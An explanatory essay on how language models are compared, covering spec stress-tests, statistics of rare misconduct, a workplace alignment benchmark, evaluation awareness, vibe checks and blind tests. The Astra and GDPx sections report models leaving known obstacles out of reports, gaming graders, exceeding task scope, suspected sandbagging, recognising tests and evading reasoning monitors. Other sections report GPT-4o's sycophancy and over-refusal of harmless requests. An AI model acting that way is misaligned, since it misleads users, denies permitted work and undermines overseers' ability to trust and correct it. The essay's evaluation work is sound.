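Some developers publish a model specification, a document that describes how they want their models to behave. The principles in a specification can conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated more than 300,000 such conflicts and compared how twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI resolved them.

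"Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models" started from a list of 3,307 values that earlier Anthropic research had found in Claude's conversations with users. The study paired the values and generated requests that were hard to answer in a way that satisfied both values in a pair. One request was about whether an internet company that serves rich cities and poor rural areas should charge the poorer communities less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower prices, while GPT-4.1 stressed profit.

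For each value, a model judge scored every response from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The standard deviation of the twelve models' scores measured how much they disagreed. If six models score 5 and six score 1, the standard deviation is 2. If eleven score 4 and one scores 0, it is only about 1.1, even though one model disagrees sharply with all the others. Someone comparing two models can subtract one score from the other.

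At least two models differed meaningfully in over 220,000 of the scenarios. Any given pair may differ much less often, because a scenario counts if any two of the twelve models differ. If each model gave an unusual response to a random tenth of the scenarios, about 72% of scenarios would contain at least one unusual response, but any two given models would differ in at most 19%. In over 70,000 scenarios, some models favoured a value that others opposed, which is more informative than the larger count.

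In the scenarios with the most disagreement, the Claude models put more weight than the others on ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. OpenAI's models tended to favour efficiency, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok more often favoured emotional depth. Other values, including business effectiveness and social equity, showed no clear pattern by company. These results exaggerate the differences users would see in ordinary requests, because they come from the scenarios that divided the models most. The list of values came from Claude's conversations, and most of the judges were Claude models, so a different list or different judges might have produced different results.

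Claude models refused potentially harmful requests up to seven times as often as other models, but they usually explained why and offered an alternative. OpenAI's o3 was the most likely to decline without explanation. Zhang and colleagues also counted outliers, responses whose scores differed significantly from those of at least nine of the other eleven models. Grok 4 had the most and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second, for nearly opposite reasons. Grok would write dark comedy routines about suicide that other models treated as harmful, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes refused harmless requests. Interpreting an outlier count therefore requires reading some of the responses.

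Models can also differ because their instructions are unclear. Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification and found that cases where all five violated it were 5 to 13 times as common in the high-disagreement scenarios. In some of these scenarios, two principles conflict. For example, when a user requests risky information that might serve legitimate research, "assume best intentions" conflicts with the safety rules. Three judges from different companies agreed only moderately on whether a response complied, scoring 0.42 on Fleiss's kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges.

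The models' positions in such conflicts often seemed arbitrary. A model that sides with the business over internet prices may side with the customer over bus fares, so a buyer who cares about one kind of conflict should test many versions of it. All twelve models are now old, and the ranking of companies may have changed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training data and other parts of development probably contributed to the differences.

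### Giving up a correct answer

A model may know a fact and still abandon it when others disagree. *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou et al., 2026) measured this by having ten copies of one model discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. In some discussions, one or three of the copies were told to keep asserting the same false answer. After each round, each copy not told to do this gave the researchers its answer privately.

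Without an attacker, 0.6% of the ordinary copies ended up with the false answer. One attacker raised that to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. The attackers were a minority in every group, and a copy alone with one attacker did only slightly worse than a copy in a group of ten. The attackers seem to have spread the false answer through persistence, without needing a majority.

Two of the models knew the same share of the facts on one set of questions but held on to them very differently:

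| Model | Facts known before the discussion | Known facts given up with three attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent's HY3 | 85% | 25% |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 85% | 80% |

This set had only 40 questions, and each model knew about 34 of the answers. Even if each fact counts as a single observation, the standard error of the 55-point gap is about 10 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. But Huang and colleagues tested only six models, none of them a leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They call the finding an existence result. It shows that models with equal knowledge can differ greatly in firmness, but not how often they do.

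The design also doesn't show why the two models differ. Every copy in a discussion, including the attackers, ran on the same model, so gpt-oss faced gpt-oss attackers and HY3 faced HY3 attackers. Part of the gap could therefore come from gpt-oss being more persuasive rather than easier to persuade. Testing both models against the same attackers would separate the two explanations.

A test that stopped after the first round would have ranked the models wrongly. Across all three sets of questions, gpt-oss was the least affected model at that point, with 23% of its ordinary copies giving the false answer. That share later rose to about 76%, while HY3's levelled off at 31%. An evaluator who read only the discussion would also have underestimated how often the copies gave the false answer. With three attackers, the ordinary copies gave it privately in 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in front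 of the group in only 19.7%.

In the private question, Huang and colleagues asked for an answer based on the model's knowledge and the discussion, so a copy might have been reporting what the group thought. When they asked again for the copy's own view, 86.4% of the false answers stayed the same. A model that ignored everyone would do perfectly on this test, but it would also ignore a correct objection. A fair comparison therefore needs a second set of discussions in which the model starts out wrong and the others are right.

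### Counting rare conduct

In those discussions, giving way was common enough to measure with a few dozen questions. Serious misconduct is usually much rarer. Suppose an evaluator runs two models 100 times each on office tasks. Model A never deletes a file without permission, and model B does so three times. If the models were equally likely to do this, each deletion would have about a one-in-two chance of falling in either model's runs, and all three would fall in the same model's runs about a quarter of the time (a *p*-value of about 0.25).

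Model A's clean record over 100 runs is also weak evidence. A model that deleted files in 3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of deleting none in 100 runs (0.97 to the power 100). After *n* runs with no events, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A company that gives the model 10,000 tasks a day could therefore have up to 300 unwanted deletions a day, even after 100 clean test runs.

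If model A never deletes a file, model B must delete one in at least six runs for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If B's true rate is 3%, the evaluator would need about 260 runs of each model for an 80% chance of seeing at least six deletions. The runs should also cover many different tasks, because 260 repetitions of one task only measure the rate on that task.

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on a much larger sample, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for its programming agent Codex. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. With that many tasks, an evaluator could detect conduct that occurs once in several thousand. But the strength of the evidence for a difference between the models depends on the number of flags. A fall from 20 to 10 gives a *p*-value of about 0.10, while a fall from 200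 to 100 would almost certainly not be due to chance.

A monitor can flag runs in which the model did nothing wrong. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs, and the monitor catches every case but also flags 1% of innocent runs. In 100,000 runs, the monitor will flag 100 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. If two models behave equally well but one has a style that triggers more false flags, that model will look worse on flags alone. People therefore have to read at least a sample of the flagged runs from each model.

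### Is GPT-6.2 Astra well aligned?

Alignment is the degree to which a model acts as its developers and users intend. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment portion of the GDPx benchmark, four times Fable 5.2's 9.3%. But Mowshowitz, who was judging something different from what the benchmark measures, wrote in thezvi that Astra "seems pretty misaligned to me".

GDPx (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) gives models long assignments in simulated workplaces. Alignment is one of its eleven domains, alongside fields such as law, finance and chip design. A model has to ask permission and protect personal data, and apparently also keep to the task's rules. According to Tamindir's Turkish report *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, models broke at least one rule in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials run in the alignment tests before Astra 6.2 came out.

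That is a strict standard, and even Astra fell short on more than 60% of the alignment portion. That portion may also contain few tasks. The benchmark's website, SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, lists 206 tasks, or about 19 per domain. If alignment has about that many, the two scores correspond to roughly seven tasks for Astra and two for Fable. Each model gets three attempts at a task, which makes the scores steadier but doesn't test the models in more situations.

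A low alignment score can also result from safety filters rather than bad conduct. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, lowered some models' scores in the cybersecurity, biology and alignment domains. If a filter stopped Fable in the middle of a legitimate task, Fable would lose points for excessive caution as if it had misbehaved. An evaluator would need to separate the runs that filters blocked from those in which the model broke a rule to know how much of the 28-point gap comes from conduct.

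Mowshowitz complained about other behaviour. He thought Astra was very good at producing what an AI grader would reward, whether or not the user wanted it, and often expanded tasks beyond what the user had asked for. He also suspected it of sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test than it could. A model can ask before it shares a patient's records and still do all of these things. His verdict draws on other people's reports and tests as well as his own impressions, so it covers more kinds of conduct than GDPx, but nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

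OpenAI's safety report compares the new Astra with GPT-6 Astra rather than with Fable. These are the main changes in conduct, as thezvi quotes them:

| What OpenAI examined | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Most alignment tests, especially of long tasks with tools | About the same |
| Reports on finished work | More likely to leave out known obstacles |
| Resistance to prompts designed to get round its refusals | Worse, after which OpenAI adjusted what it refuses |
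| Signs of recognising a test | More |
| Evading monitors that read its reasoning | Better at it in some tests |

OpenAI's finding of little change is hard to reconcile with the jump on GDPx. SemiAnalysis described Fable's 9.3% as the previous best, and it had already tested GPT-6 Astra, so the new Astra must have scored at least about four times as high as the old one. One explanation is that OpenAI's tests put little weight on asking permission, a behavior that may have changed a great deal. Another is that filters lowered the old Astra's score more than the new one's. According to Tamindir, SemiAnalysis said that filters had lowered the old model's overall score.

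Comparing particular kinds of conduct is more useful to a buyer. A hospital might care most about the privacy of its records, where the GDPx result favours Astra. A software company that relies on a model's own account of its work has more reason to worry about the omitted obstacles. The company could test both models by planting a fault they can't repair and counting how often each model mentions it in its final report.

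In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Repeating this with Astra and Fable would show how Fable does on the tests where Astra hardly changed. It would also reduce the risk that a model's results reflect training on situations very like those in its developer's own tests.

### Recognising a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which limits every result in this area. In its safety report for the previous Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, limits what the alignment results show about the model's conduct outside tests.

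Suppose model A breaks a rule in 10% of runs when it treats the situation as real, but in only 1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate will be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. Model B never recognises a test and breaks the rule in 4% of runs, both in tests and in real use. The test ranks A as safer, although A breaks the rule two and a half times as often as B in real use. Adding more runs would make the evaluator more confident in this ranking without correcting it.

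Evaluators often check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for signs that it recognises a test. They could then set aside the runs in which the model mentions one. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and Mowshowitz believes that the previous Astra already did this. The new model is better at evading monitors of its reasoning, which makes such cases harder to find. Discarding the runs that mention a test can also skew the comparison, because the remaining runs may come from easier or less suspicious scenarios.

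Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. In the simulated business where Fable suspected traps, its caution probably lowered its score. Astra's results on biological threats varied between testers. Its scores on OpenAI's high-level tests fell slightly, while two outside groups, Sequitur Research and SecureBio, found large improvements and a mixture of gains and losses, respectively. Mowshowitz thinks Astra may have recognized the tests and held back, but the three sets of tests may have measured different skills.

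Astra's habit of asking permission may extend beyond tests, because reviewers at Every found it too quick to stop when they gave it their own work.

An evaluator can make a test harder for a model to recognise by building it from real work. A company could take jobs its staff finished last year, restore the files to how they were before each job, and have both models do the jobs in a sealed copy of its systems. The names, messy folders and irrelevant emails would be genuine, though a model might still notice old dates or a missing internet connection. To check whether the results carry over to real use, the company can count the same behaviours during the test and the first few months of use, such as how often each model asks permission, changes something outside its task or leaves a known problem out of its report.

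## Using impressions and analogies where measurement fails

People usually form an opinion about two models long before anyone has compared them carefully. They rely on that opinion most when the quality they care about has no agreed definition, when a proper test would cost too much, or when a model is so new that only its developer has published results. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is an example of the first case. In *On GPT-4.5* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz asked "What even is 'taste'?" and wrote that he recognised what was unique about the model but couldn't find precise words for it.

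Users call an informal assessment of this kind a vibe check. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, tried vibe checks that month because he no longer knew which benchmarks to trust. He soon distrusted vibe checks too, because they rely on a few examples and testers tend to see what they expect.

Some qualities go unmeasured only because nobody has tried to measure them. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI at work, complained that OpenAI had launched GPT-4.5 with the usual coding and academic tests, even though critical thinking and idea generation can also be measured. Another user noticed that the model did well on easy questions about very obscure topics, and suggested a benchmark of such questions. Li's 2026 test of rare facts is close to that proposal. The user's impression was useful because it identified the kind of question that would show the difference.

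### GPT-4.5 and "big model smell"

Sam Altman warned at the launch that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks" and called it a different kind of intelligence. Fortune (2025) reported his claim that it was the first AI that felt like talking to a thoughtful person. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes the model as the company's largest and claims that it has more "EQ", or emotional intelligence, and a better grasp of hints and unstated expectations. These are some of the scores that OpenAI published with it:

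| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (programming) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard chat model at the time, on all of these tests. It disappointed people because it lost badly in mathematics and software repair to o3-mini, a cheap model that reasons before it answers, and because it cost so much. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) gives its price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o.

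OpenAI illustrated the claim about EQ with a user who says they are going through a tough time after failing a test. GPT-4.5 replies with a few sentences of sympathy and asks whether the user wants to talk or would like a distraction. The other reply in the example lists six pieces of advice. Many people would prefer the short reply, but the difference can still be measured. A tool such as VibeCheck would probably detect it, and a simple program could count how often each model answers an unhappy user with a list.

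OpenAI also had people compare answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. They preferred GPT-4.5's answers on 63.2% of requests for professional work, and on 56.8% and 57.0% of the other two types of request. Nathan Labenz, quoted in thezvi, pointed out that the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 only 70% of the time, so 63% is a respectable lead. But on the other two types, people still preferred the answer from GPT-4o, a far cheaper model, about 43% of the time.

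Enthusiasts said that GPT-4.5 had "big model smell". Rob Haisfield explained that this meant the model was smart, wise and creative in ways that other models were not. He got a similar impression from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although he thought GPT-4.5 was by far the biggest model available. If a smaller model can give the same impression, the impression is a poor indicator of a model's size.

Scott Wu, whose company builds AI programming agents, said that GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar overall scores on the company's coding benchmark, but GPT-4.5 was stronger on tasks that involved designing a system and the connections between its parts, while Claude was stronger at writing and editing code. Anyone with results for the individual tasks could check this.

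### Karpathy's blind poll

Karpathy had early access to GPT-4.5 and thought everything about it was a little better, but he found it hard to point to clear examples, so he tried a public test. In a post reproduced in Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price*, he said he had picked five amusing prompts that called for creativity, humour and general understanding. For each prompt, he posted one answer from GPT-4.5 and one from an older model on X, without naming the models, and let people vote for the better one. He called the older model GPT-4, but Willison identifies it as GPT-4o, so it is uncertain which version he used.

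GPT-4.5 lost four of the five votes. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet* lists the model's shares as 56%, 43%, 35%, 35% and 36%, an average of 41%. The order of the answers doesn't explain the result, because the answer labelled A got 49% of the votes on average. Mowshowitz also judged the five pairs and preferred the older model's answer in three.

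Karpathy offered several explanations. People with good taste might have noticed something that the majority missed, he and other admirers might have imagined the difference, the examples might have been poor, or the sample might have been too small. The number of prompts was certainly too small, because everyone voted on the same five pairs of answers, regardless of how many people voted. If the two models were equally likely to win on any prompt, GPT-4.5 would win at most one of five about 19% of the time. If it won on 57% of prompts overall, as OpenAI's figures suggest, it would still do this badly about 11% of the time. The poll is therefore weak evidence about the models in general, but it shows that five examples chosen by an admirer didn't make GPT-4.5's advantages visible to most voters.

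Taste is hard to test as an explanation if the only evidence that someone has it is that they prefer GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz recognised this problem, though he believed that "taste" referred to something real. Researchers could check by choosing people with good taste in advance, perhaps by their published work, and having each judge 20 new pairs of responses without seeing the models' names. If these people can all see something that others miss, they should agree with one another more often than other voters do.

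Readers of the LessWrong copy of *On GPT-4.5* also argued about the pairs. One found the two answers in each pair strikingly similar and mostly bad, and thought the appeals to taste were an accidental admission of defeat. This reader recalled that when GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out, people quickly found examples where the new model was plainly better. Another replied that the comparison was unfair because GPT-4o was already much better than the original GPT-4, so the gap to GPT-4.5 was smaller. A third said that other published examples had changed their mind in GPT-4.5's favour. Examples that people choose after seeing the answers can show that a difference exists, but not how often a user would encounter it.

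### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Two months later, OpenAI trusted its measurements over its testers' impressions and regretted it. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

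Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran the model on prepared sets of test questions, including some about behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version while the rest kept the old one, and those who got it seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who spent time talking to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company weighed the staff's doubts against the good results and released the update.

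By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test could easily have missed the problem because OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users both to judge A/B tests and, in part, to train the update. If people tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up, the training makes the model more flattering, and the flattery then counts as an improvement in the A/B test. A larger test would have had the same fault. The staff testers were comparing the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles, so their doubts added information that the ratings lacked.

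Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI reached much the same conclusion and promised to let human impressions block a release even when the numbers look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

This case is good evidence that testers' doubts deserve investigation, but it doesn't show how often such doubts are right. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw, and testers have doubts about 80% of the flawed updates and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would doubt 8 flawed ones and 27 sound ones, so only 23% of their doubts would be right. That would justify a few more days of testing, but not cancelling every update that a tester doubts. A company could estimate the real figures by recording testers' doubts before each release and checking later which were right.

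OpenAI could also have tried to measure the testers' vague feeling. It might have asked them which answers bothered them, guessed that the model was too eager to agree, and given both versions the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. If the new version praised the plan far more when it was presented as the user's, and the old version didn't, the testers would have had a number to weigh against the A/B test results.

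### When a tester's intuition deserves trust

The same question arises in professions where people must make quick judgments that they can't fully explain. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle when such judgments are reliable. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. They expected to disagree but reached a shared answer.

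They describe skilled intuition as recognition. An expert notices a familiar sign, which brings the right response to mind. This requires an environment with reliable signs and a person who has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect serious infections before blood tests came back positive. Long-term political forecasters don't, because the events they forecast are too irregular for anyone to learn the signs.

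Software developers who test models on their own code come closest to meeting these conditions. A model behaves fairly consistently as long as its version stays the same, and a developer who suspects that a fix is wrong can often run the program and find out within minutes. After hundreds of such cases, the developer's sense that a change looks suspicious is probably some evidence that it is wrong. But developers replace their models every few months, and a sign that was reliable in one model may mean nothing in the next. For example, hesitant explanations might accompany wrong answers in an old model but careful answers in its successor.

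A tester who judges whether an answer is wise or deep usually gets no feedback showing whether that judgment was right. Every's testers, who disliked Astra's prose, are in a better position than most because they publish for a living and see how readers respond. But that experience taught them what suits their own readers, so they are less reliable judges of a legal memo. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise and consider it the rule among professionals.

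Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who had intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling each patient's tongue without washing his hands, and so infected them himself. Model testers can similarly confirm their own expectations. Someone who believes Fable is the deeper model may bring it their most interesting problems, write longer prompts and read the replies more patiently. Fable's answers will then seem deeper, partly because of this extra effort.

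Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. Kahneman and Klein point out that people feel sure when their evidence is consistent, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. Mowshowitz noted that those who rated GPT-4.5 highly were mostly very confident. One of them, Aaron Ng, had continued one conversation for two days and said that anyone who talked to the model for long enough would agree with him. That conversation gave him many impressions, but they all came from his own topics and way of asking questions.

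The nurse study suggests how to make better use of a good tester's instincts. The nurses couldn't say how they recognised an infection, so researchers asked them about particular infants and worked out which signs the nurses had responded to. Some of these signs weren't yet in the medical literature, and the researchers then taught them to new nurses. An evaluator can likewise ask a tester for the five answers that seemed most off and look for what those answers have in common.

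Writing the signs down may even improve on the tester's judgment. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality test results. A statistical formula that imitated a clinician's judgments was almost always more accurate than that clinician, because it treated similar cases more consistently. A checklist could help a tester in the same way, if it contains the signs that matter.

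### What an analogy predicts

People often sum up their impressions of a model in an analogy. A good analogy helps a buyer guess how the model will do on untested tasks, so it's worth working out what each analogy implies and where it might fail.

Mowshowitz treats intelligence and wisdom as separate abilities when he says Astra has very high intelligence and "very low wisdom". If he is right, Astra should do best on hard problems with a precise definition of success, and lose its advantage when it has to work out what the user wants. A buyer could test this by writing two versions of each of 30 tasks, one with full instructions and one as vague as a typical email, and checking whether Astra's results drop more than Fable's on the vague versions.

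The analogy misleads when it suggests that wisdom is a single quality. We call people wise for knowing what others mean, when to stop and what to keep private, and we expect these abilities to go together. Astra was poor at guessing what some users wanted but did far better than Fable on the alignment portion of GDPx. A buyer told only that Astra lacks wisdom would not have expected it to protect personal data better than Fable.

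Comparisons with human personality have the same weakness. A careful accountant is probably careful about other things too, so knowing someone's character helps to predict what they will do in a new situation. It is much less certain that a model's habits carry over from one kind of task to another. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes a programmer who was impressed that Fable debugged software methodically, taking measurements and confirming that the fix worked before it declared success. The programmer called this part of the model's personality. If that is right, Fable should also check the sums in a budget and the quotations in an essay, but it may do neither if it learned the habit only from practice at programming. Testing it on a few budgets and essays with planted errors would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

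OpenAI's own results partly contradict Altman's comparison of GPT-4.5 to a "thoughtful person". A thoughtful person admits when they don't know something. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and OpenAI gives its hallucination rate, the share it answered falsely, as 37.1%. If both figures are shares of all the questions, GPT-4.5 declined to answer only about 0.4% of them, while the older reasoning model o1 declined about 9%. GPT-4.5 may still give good personal advice, but users would have been wrong to trust it to recognise the limits of its knowledge.

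The Algorithmic Bridge compared GPT-4.5 to a toddler with brilliant parents, and reasoning models to a decent adult who has studied mathematics at college. It used the comparison to explain OpenAI's plans, since a developer can train a strong general model further to reason. The comparison is less helpful to a user because, unlike a toddler, a model on sale improves only if its developer trains it again.

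Mowshowitz also compared Fable 5.2 to a bazooka. He wrote in thezvi that for most purposes it won't be appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, but that it is the right choice for very difficult, complex or long tasks. Anthropic's published results partly support him:

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 58.7% | 74.6% |
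| CursorBench 4.0 (programming) | 58% | 60% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| ProgramBench (programming) | 91.2% | 85.6% |

Fable was far ahead in scientific work, about level on two other tests and behind on ProgramBench. Its advantage evidently depends on the kind of difficulty as well as the amount, since the first two benchmarks were about equally hard for Opus, but Fable gained 16 points on one and 2 on the other. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, which is extremely hard for every model, Fable scored 7.2%, compared with 6.4% for the best earlier Claude model and 8.6% for Astra.

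Mowshowitz uses Opus for editing because he finds it better at that, although the analogy of a bigger weapon also implies that Fable should never do worse than Opus if cost is no object. More effort can also hurt performance, as it did for the previous Fable on the programming test FrontierCode. *Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1* (2026) relays Anthropic's explanation that the model kept making extra edits at higher effort, which the scoring program marked as errors.

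The analogy works better as advice about spending. Drew Breunig, whom Willison (2026) quotes, recalled that people began to think about which model to use for which work because Fable was so expensive and cheaper models were good enough for most code. The advice holds even if nobody knows exactly which tasks Fable is better at, because a user can start with a cheaper model and switch to Fable when it fails.

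### Why size rarely gets the credit it deserves, or deserves the credit it gets

Someone who says a model has "big model smell" is claiming that it has a certain quality and that its size is the cause. The claim about size is much harder to support because developers of leading models seldom publish parameter counts. OpenAI said only that GPT-4.5 was its largest model. The Algorithmic Bridge repeated a guess that it had 10 to 15 trillion parameters, but called this pure speculation.

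Karpathy reported that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much computation in pre-training as GPT-4, but we can't work out its size from that either. Pre-training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used for each token multiplied by the number of tokens, so ten times the computation could mean a model ten times as large, a model of the same size trained on ten times as much text, or something in between.

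Even an exact parameter count wouldn't have settled the matter, because OpenAI changed several things at once. On its launch page, the company mentions more data, a different design, and new post-training techniques that used data from smaller models. It credits these techniques with improving the model's "understanding of nuance, and natural conversation". OpenAI therefore attributed much of what users put down to size to post-training instead. One sceptic quoted in thezvi also suspected that any magic people detected came from reinforcement learning, a post-training method that rewards good answers.

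Users also knew that GPT-4.5 was a very large model. They had read OpenAI's announcement and seen the price, and the slow responses reminded them of its size. Willison waited 112 seconds for it to draw a pelican on a bicycle. Some people probably saw more depth in an answer because they expected depth and had waited for it.

The phrase came back in 2026 with a somewhat different meaning. People had applied it to GPT-4.5 mainly for its humour, conversation and style, but the programmer who admired Fable's debugging used it to describe a methodical way of working. A developer could probably teach that habit to a much smaller model by rewarding it for checking its fixes. Willison wrote that Fable "feels big", and not only because of its speed and cost. Sloan (2026), in *Fable is very good*, sensed "incredible mass" and thought of the starship in *Star Trek*. Panganiban, in *Fable is... okay*,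 had expected a model twice as smart as Opus and found one that felt like Opus with a better memory.

These reports have some value. Osmani, in *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5*, described the model as a colleague who notices what you didn't, and gave the example of a bug in video-calling software that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had both missed. Another programmer could give all three models a set of similar bugs and count how many each one finds. But a higher count for Fable would show only that it finds more bugs, and the cause could still be its training.

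Open models allow a fairer test of the smell because their sizes are public. A researcher could take several sizes from one family, choose prompts that all of them answer correctly, and ask enthusiasts to rank the unlabelled answers by depth. If the rankings followed the parameter counts, people could detect something that correlates with size. If they didn't, the smell of a closed model would be no evidence of its size, and a buyer could estimate that size better with a test of rare facts.

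### Putting an impression to the test

Anyone can test an impression in an afternoon with two models and a helper. The tester first writes down a prediction that could turn out to be false. It should name the task and the expected difference, so "When I ask for comments on a draft, I will be able to pick out Fable's comments, because they will question the argument and Astra's will correct the sentences" is much better than "Fable is deeper."

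The tester then chooses the prompts before seeing any answers. Twenty requests drawn at random from past work are better than twenty invented ones, which may favour the model the tester already likes. Both models get the same wording, the same standing instructions and one attempt each. The helper collects all the answers before showing them to the tester, so that response speed can't reveal the model, removes any mention of a model's name, and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which answer comes first. The tester reads each pair, writes down a guess at which model wrote which answer, and learns the results only at the end.

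Pure guessing would give about 10 correct identifications out of 20, but luck can easily produce 12 or 13. The chance of getting at least *k* right by guessing is the number of ways to get *k* or more right, divided by 2^20, or 1,048,576:

| Correct out of 20 | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing |
|---|---|
| 12 | 25.2% |
| 13 | 13.2% |
| 14 | 5.8% |
| 15 | 2.1% |
| 16 | 0.6% |

The tester therefore needs 15 correct to beat chance at the 5% level. If ten colleagues each take the test and none of them can tell the models apart, there is about a 19% chance that at least one will get 15 or more. A colleague who passes in such a group should repeat the test with new prompts before anyone concludes that they can tell the models apart.

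A score below 15 doesn't show that the models are alike. A person who can identify the right model 75% of the time will reach 15 only about 62% of the time, and one who can do so 65% of the time will reach it about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 65% ability, the tester needs about 70 pairs. Each pair should use a different prompt, since repeating a few prompts would have the same weakness as Karpathy's poll.

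A tester can pass the test and still be wrong about the reason. They may have recognised Fable by its headings or a favourite phrase, as a computer classifier can. The helper can reduce this risk by converting all the answers to plain text, and the tester can write down the reason for each choice. For the prediction about draft comments, a second person who doesn't know the models' names should also count how many comments question the argument.

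A tester may identify every answer correctly and still like both models equally, so preference needs a separate count. If the tester marks a preferred answer in each pair, the threshold is again 15 choices out of 20 for the same model. This time the probability of reaching it by chance is about 4%, because either model could have come out ahead.

Yuchen Jin, an AI engineer who comments on new models, said in 2026 that he couldn't tell three leading models apart in most of his daily use. A blind test could check this. A helper would pick requests at random from his history, send each one to a randomly chosen model of the three, and ask him to name the model that wrote the answer. He would be right about a third of the time by guessing, so he would need at least 11 correct out of 20 to show he was doing better than chance.

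If he got only 7 right, that would fit his remark but hardly confirm it, because someone with a modest ability to tell the models apart could easily score the same. Supporting a claim that someone can't tell models apart takes more trials, just as supporting a claim of equal accuracy takes more questions. In a two-way test, 10 correct out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 27% to 73%. With 50 correct out of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%, so any ability to tell the models apart is slight at best.

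Jin limited his remark to "most daily use", so it is consistent with Mowshowitz's view that Fable's advantage appears mainly on very hard tasks. To check, Jin could take the test twice, with 100 ordinary requests and then with 100 of the hardest problems he has met at work. If he did no better than chance on the ordinary requests, he could use the cheapest of the three models for them. The results on the hard problems would help him decide whether to keep paying for another.
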